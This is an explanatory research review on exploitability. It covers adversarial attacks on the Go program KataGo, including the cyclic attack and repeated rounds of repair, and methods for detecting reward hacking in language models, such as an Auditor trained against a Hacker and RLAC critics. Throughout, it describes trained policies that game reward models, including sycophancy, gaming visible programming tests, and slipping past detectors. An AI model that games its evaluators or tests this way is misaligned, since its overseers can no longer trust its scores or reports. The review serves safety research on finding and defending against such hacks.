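In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then v = 0. If x plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an attacker earns r − s on average by always playing paper, p − r by always playing scissors, and s − p by always playing rock. The exploitability of x is the largest of these numbers, and it is zero only if x plays each move a third of the time. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25.

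Suppose two players learn only by playing each other, and neither ever tries paper. Rock beats scissors and draws with rock, so both players end up always playing rock. Every game is a draw, neither player can gain by switching to scissors, and the average score is the same as under optimal play. But each player's exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because a newcomer who plays paper would win every game.

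A training partner cannot expose a weakness that it shares with the policy, and a judge trained alongside the policy can have the same problem. A new attacker has not settled into a pattern with its target, and it can keep learning while the target stays fixed. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the result is still only a lower bound on exploitability because a poorly trained attacker can miss weaknesses.

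Developers can run this test on either the policy or the judge. To check a policy before release, they would freeze it and train a new critic to find its faults. To check a judge they want to reuse, they would freeze it and train a new policy to produce bad outputs that the judge scores highly.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it was far stronger than any human player when researchers first attacked it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained new programs to beat a frozen copy of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attackers could query KataGo's network for its evaluation of any position but had no access to its weights. They learned only from their own moves, and they played earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

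The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

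Researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This *cyclic attack* won about 96% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Against the version without the passing rule, it won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%.

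The attacker beat KataGo but was not good at Go, and it lost to amateurs whom KataGo could beat. Cebra and Strang point out that this is a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, in a game that players had traditionally considered free of them. Their result that cycles tend to fade among similar players may explain why this one stayed hidden. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before.

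### Repeated attack and repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that involved the cyclic attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the repaired versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on games played 18% against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The other defence was a new Go program trained with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the flaw.

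The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each version. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repairs | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
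| KataGo after a year of repairs | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same version | Attacker with a new, non-cyclic trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo five months later | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same version | Attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

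The repairs worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on. In early 2024, its developer added positions from the two attackers in the second and third rows to the training data. The cyclic attacker's win rate then fell from 65% to 3%, and the win rate of the attacker with the new trick fell from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an older cyclic attacker against the new version, and it won 75% of its games. The retraining took 293 days of processing on a single graphics chip, about 0.7% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo.

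The nine rounds gave a similar result. KataGo learned to beat each attacker and could still beat all the earlier ones, apparently because its training data included games from every previous round. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack that varied the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. People who know how to stop one version can stop them all, but KataGo did not generalise this way.

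The defences did make attacks harder. The outside attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and another outside attacker's win rate fell from 91% at 512 positions to 5% at 4,096. But the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. Repeated repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of its games against the original version.

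A failed attack can wrongly suggest that a repair has worked. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attackers did poorly unless KataGo searched very little, but the ninth-round attacker later beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a long time before suddenly finding a strategy that worked.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer another defence, which combines transformer layers with the type of layer KataGo uses so that the network can more easily use information from the whole board. On 24 games from the original attack, their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed fell from 70% to 24%. However, they did not train a new attacker against their program. KataGo's earlier repairs had also done well against recorded or frozen attacks, so this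 result is weak evidence of how the new design would fare against a new attacker.

### How far Go resembles reward learning

Training a judge against one policy, like training a Go program against one attacker, covers only the weaknesses that this opponent finds. A judge can be trained on every hack the policy has produced and still miss a slightly different one. In the Go experiments, finding exploits also took more computation than fixing them, about 18 times as much over the nine rounds. If this also holds for language models, developers may learn more from better ways of finding hacks than from more frequent judge updates.

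Go has exact rules for who won, which makes both attack and defence easier to study. Every game KataGo lost was a real failure, and every example in its repair data had a correct result. A learned reward model has no such rules to check against, so the labels in its repair data can be wrong. Language also allows far more outputs than Go has legal moves. Both differences suggest that reward models will be harder to repair than KataGo.

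Unlike a dedicated attacker, a policy in ordinary training usually trains for a limited time under a KL penalty, and it may improve at the intended task if that is easier than hacking. High exploitability means that a hack exists, but training may not find it. KataGo also stayed fixed while the attackers trained against it, whereas a co-evolving judge keeps changing. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers search for weaknesses. But a policy is usually fixed once released, and users can then keep looking for its faults.

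### An auditor that reads the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker against a frozen reward model, along with a detector for its hacks. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that learns to write responses with high reward. The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

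$$R + \lambda \log A,$$

minus a KL penalty, so it gains most from responses that score highly and also get past the Auditor.

The Auditor's input is h, the list of numbers in the reward model's last layer before the final score, rather than the response text. The score discards most of the information in h, so two responses with the same score can have very different values of h. In a test on 500 good responses and 500 hacks, all with high rewards, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the hacks. The Auditor's average ratings were 0.89 and 0.21, respectively.

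To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues needed examples of both kinds. The good examples were responses that people had preferred, which the researchers also checked with a separate measure for each task. Choosing the bad examples was harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses might really be good. For each prompt, the method compares the Hacker's response with a preferred response and a rejected one:

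1. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's reward, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the Hacker's reward is no higher, G is zero.
2. C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, using the values of h. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles.
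3. The method selects responses with a high value of S = (1 − C)G as bad examples.

Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, S is 0.15, and the Hacker's response looks like a stronger version of what people preferred. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the response looks like a hack. No person or checker has confirmed this, so the rule could put an excellent but unfamiliar kind of answer among the bad examples. In these experiments the rule still worked about as well as selecting examples with task-specific checks. The Auditor rated a random good response above a random hack 82% of the time with the rule and 80% with the checks.

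After this stage, the researchers froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with γ set to 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated at 0.21 keeps 4%.

They compared this method with ways of repairing the reward model itself. One, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) by Bukharin and colleagues, searches for responses on which several reward models disagree, then retrains the reward model on them. Another retrains the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, without an Auditor. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test cheating means passing visible programming tests without solving the problem.

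| Reward during training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Test cheating | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on disagreements | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
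| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The policies in the table had not helped to produce the repair data, but they started from the same initial model, so they are new attackers only in a limited sense. Retraining the reward model on disagreements prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy but only about 40% of the rise in test cheating. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the reward models shared biases from the same training data. If so, they would not disagree about hacks that they all overrated. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so it may understate how well retraining can work.

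The Auditor did better, but the new policy still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. That policy was also a weaker attacker than the Hacker. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, its rate of confirmed hacks fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because this reward also favours good answers. They argue that an Auditor trained against a dedicated Hacker can withstand ordinary training. But they do not report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, the kind of test that KataGo's repairs failed.

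The closest test to a new attacker used hacks from tasks each Auditor had not trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length detected the other fault fairly well, rating a good response above a hack 75% to 77% of the time. When training or testing involved programming, the figure was only 55% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered test cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on programming lowered it to 19.6%. A new attacker with an unfamiliar kind of hack might therefore get past the Auditor fairly easily.

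### A critic with an outside check

*RLAC* avoids unconfirmed hacks because an external validator checks each fault that the critic reports. In its main biography experiment, a policy with 8 billion parameters wrote eight sentences about each person. Training raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim during training reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

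Freezing the critic made it much less useful. In tests with a smaller policy, about 19% of the claims the frozen critic flagged as wrong were actually wrong. Picking claims at random would have done almost as well, since about 17.5% of all claims in the finished policy's biographies were wrong. The policy had also learned to make fewer claims, which gave it a slightly higher share of correct claims than the policy trained with an updated critic (82.5% against 81.7%). With the updated critic, the policy made more correct claims than before training, and about 40% of the claims the critic flagged were still wrong after 16 rounds.

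Even the updated critic was far from the strongest possible one. The finished policy still made almost five false claims per biography on average, so a perfect critic would find a real error in nearly every biography. The policy was probably getting full reward for many biographies that contained errors. The final evaluation counted all the false claims, which is a stricter test than training a new critic. But it used the same validator as training, so any mistakes the validator makes affect both.

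Programs cannot be checked this completely, because nobody can run every possible test. Over three rounds of training, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the updated critic solved 93.3% of a standard set of 164 programming problems, against 92.1% with the frozen critic, a difference of only two problems.

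These problems came with fixed tests that did not adapt to the policy's weaknesses. The main experiments did not train a new critic against the finished policy to search for bugs that both the fixed tests and the original critic had missed. If a new critic found many more bugs than the original critic, the policy had probably learned to avoid the original critic's tests more than to write correct programs. A result of few bugs would be more convincing the longer the new critic had trained.
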